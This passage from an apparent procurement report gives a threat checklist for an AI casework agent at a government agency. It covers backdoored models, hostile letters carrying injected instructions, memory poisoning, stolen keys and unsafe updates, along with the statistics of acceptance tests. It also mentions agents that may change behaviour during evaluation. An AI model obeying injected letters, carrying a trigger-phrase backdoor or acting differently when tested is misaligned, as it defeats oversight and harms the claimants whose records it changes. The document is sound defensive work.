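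### The illustrative checklist

The complete checklist applies the same steps to all eight threats.

| Threat and stage | Control and who applies it | Evidence | Pass condition | Contract term | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notice of a move (design) | Agency: staff approval and a confirmation to the old address | Demonstration in the case system | No change without approval; a confirmation follows every change | Vendor supports the approval step in every version | The address procedure changes |
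| Backdoored model (development) | Developer and vendor: control over training data and model files | Sources of the model, fine-tuning data and recorded sessions; results of backdoor tests | Vendor identifies every source it used and explains any gaps | Notice of suspected tampering; remedy for false statements | The model changes, or someone reports poisoning at a source |
| Tampered scanning software (development) | Vendor: approved versions; host: blocked connections | Component list, connection log and permission tests | Approved versions only; no other connections; no access to the key | New list with each release; notice of a compromise | A component changes or someone reports a flaw |
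| Disclosure across cases (deployment) | Agency and integrator: access to one registered case | Permission list; attempts to open other files | The case system refuses every attempt | No wider access without written consent | Permissions or the case system change |
| Stolen key (deployment) | Agency and vendor: short-lived keys tied to one server | Attempts to use a key elsewhere and after it expires | Both attempts fail; the agency can disable the account within 15 minutes | Notice of stolen credentials, even if the model is unaffected | Hosting changes or the supplier has a breach |
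| Hostile letter (operation) | Agency: limits in the case system; vendor: a resistant model | Demonstration, letter test and action records | No forbidden change accepted, or requested in 300 letters; 95 of 100 genuine moves handled correctly | Access to records; right to repeat the test | The model, instructions, tools or known attacks change |
| Memory poisoning (operation) | Vendor: a source for each note; agency: no reliance on notes as proof | False claims in test letters, followed by a later session | Every note shows its source; no later session treats a false claim as proof | Agency can read, correct and delete all notes | The memory system changes or staff find a false note |
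| Unsafe update (operation) | Vendor: notice and a delay; agency: a new test | Version numbers; results for both models | No unexplained new success; the fallback works | 30 days' notice; right to reject or suspend | Any update, or notice that a model will be withdrawn |

The row on forged notices relies partly on the confirmation sent to the old address. It does not require the agent to recognise a forgery, because a well-written false letter may contain nothing unusual and could fool a caseworker too.

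### What the agency can find out, by stage

The agency can verify some checklist items from documents and test others itself. It has to take the supplier's word for some, and it cannot settle a few at the time of purchase.

| Stage | Checkable from documents | Testable by the buyer | Resting on the supplier's word | Impossible to settle at purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Actions that need approval | Refusal of unapproved changes; confirmation letters | Whether the design has hidden functions | Whether busy caseworkers will keep checking properly |
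| Development | Component versions; stated sources of data | Connections and access to the key, if the agency hosts the agent | Who could alter training data; the quality of backdoor tests | Whether the model has an undiscovered backdoor |
| Deployment | Permission list; authority statement | Access to other files; expired or misplaced keys; revocation | How the vendor protects keys on its own servers | Whether someone will later breach the supplier |
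| Operation | Terms on notice, records and retesting | Hostile and genuine letters; memory; switching off the agent | Whether the supplier reports every change and incident | New attacks and the behaviour of future models |

The agency can test more items at the deployment stage than at any other, because it owns the case system and can see what the system blocks. For the most important development items, the agency must rely on what the supplier tells it. In operation, the agency can test the current agent, but the result becomes less useful as models and attacks change. Most design items are easy to test, but if an approval step is missing, the agency can do little except reject the product or build the step into its own system.

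An item can move between groups. If the supplier hosts the agent, the agency may have to take the supplier's word that outside connections are blocked instead of testing the block itself. If the agency obtains the model file and can hire a specialist, it could run some of the backdoor tests itself, though a clean result would not prove that the model has no backdoor.

Koch and Wellbrock also use four groups, but they classify requirements by where a control can work: at design time only, while the agent runs, in an audit afterwards, or through human judgement. The buyer's groups are based on who can obtain the evidence. For example, software could block a connection while the agent runs, but the agency may not be able to verify the block on a vendor's server.

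The agency can also use these groups to compare bids. It can score documents and test results, and ask for specific signed statements where it has to rely on the supplier. But it should not give a bidder points for promising that its model has no undiscovered backdoor. For that threat, the agency should rely on the approval rule, which would stop a trigger phrase from changing an address. The approval rule would not stop the model from misstating a benefit rule in a draft, so a caseworker would still need to check the draft.

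### What an acceptance test can prove

Suppose 300 hostile letters produce no forbidden requests. The true success rate could still be above zero. By the formula for repeated attempts, an agent with a true success rate of *p* has a (1 − p)^n chance of no successes in *n* independent letters. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

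The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when *n* is large.

| Letters with no success | 95% upper bound | Successes in 1,000 similar letters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A run of 300 trials without a successful attack is compatible with a success rate of up to 1%, or about ten successes in 1,000 similar hostile letters. An agent with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time, but that does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 1%.

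This calculation works only if the letters are independent. If the agency wrote ten letters and changed only the names to make 300, it would have tested little more than ten attacks. If each attack either always worked or never did, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that work would be about 26%. Sending one letter 300 times would show only how consistently the agent responds to that letter.

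Dehghantanha recommends reporting results with confidence intervals for each route of attack, which matters when a test mixes several kinds. If the 300 letters are split equally among six kinds of attack, each kind gets 50 trials and an upper bound of 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% for every kind would take about 1,800 letters.

Repeated testing can also make a weak agent look good. If each letter has a 1% chance of successfully attacking the agent, the agent has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300 letters. If the vendor may take the test ten times and submit its best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%. The contract should therefore fix the number of attempts and require the vendor to report every run. After a repair, the agency should use new letters, because the vendor may have fixed only the agent's response to the old ones.

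The bound doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. The calculation treats the test letters as a random sample of the letters the agent will receive, but attackers look for a method that works instead of choosing one at random. If the agency tests only hidden paragraphs in English, an attack through a scanned image could succeed 80% of the time without affecting the test result. In CAISI's hijacking study, the success rate rose sharply when only the attack changed.

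The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Test letters should therefore look like ordinary mail and arrive through the ordinary queue, mixed with harmless letters. The sample will still contain only the attacks that the people who wrote it thought of, so the agency also needs the limits in the case system to guard against other attacks.

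### The paperwork objection

Critics argue that checklists reward suppliers for producing documents. An experienced supplier can employ people to fill in forms, while a smaller one with a safer product may lose points for missing paperwork. Officials may also feel that they have dealt with a risk once every box has an answer.

This objection has official support in the United States. Vought's memorandum withdrew earlier software security rules that, in his view, "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The memorandum gives no data on what the rules cost or whether they prevented attacks, so it is better evidence of policy than of the rules' effects.

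Vought still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and to develop assurance policies that match their risks, and he lets them continue using the old attestation form. He objects mainly to uniform demands. A checklist derived from one agent's threats partly avoids this problem, but only if buyers repeat the derivation for each agent. An agency that reused the casework checklist to buy a programming agent would ask about address changes and overlook the agent's ability to run commands.

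The objection is strongest for items that rest on the supplier's word, since a dishonest supplier can sign a false statement. It is much weaker for tests, because a supplier can't use a certificate to make the agency's case system refuse an unapproved change. If a bidder provides excellent documents but fails that test, the agency should reject the bid whatever its total score.

Checklists also go out of date. The answers describe the product on the day of the check, and the questions reflect the attacks known when the checklist was written. Contract terms can partly address this by requiring notice of changes, allowing new tests and letting the agency stop the service. GSA's clause shows that such terms are possible in a government contract. The clause gives a broader right to suspend a model than the June draft did, which, Will reports, allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt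 with performance problems.

These rights have practical limits. Someone has to pay for the new tests and write new hostile letters, so the agency should budget for both before it signs. Notice helps only if the supplier knows about a change and reports it. The checklist should show the date of each check beside the answer, and any event that triggers a new check should reopen the question.

Stopping the service can also be expensive. According to Will, if an agency terminates a contract for cause, GSA's clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the cap would be $100,000, so if removing the agent cost $150,000, the agency could have to pay the remaining $50,000. It would also need caseworkers to answer the letters. An agency that has let those staff go may keep using an agent it no longer trusts, so it should practise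 working without the agent while the service is still running normally.
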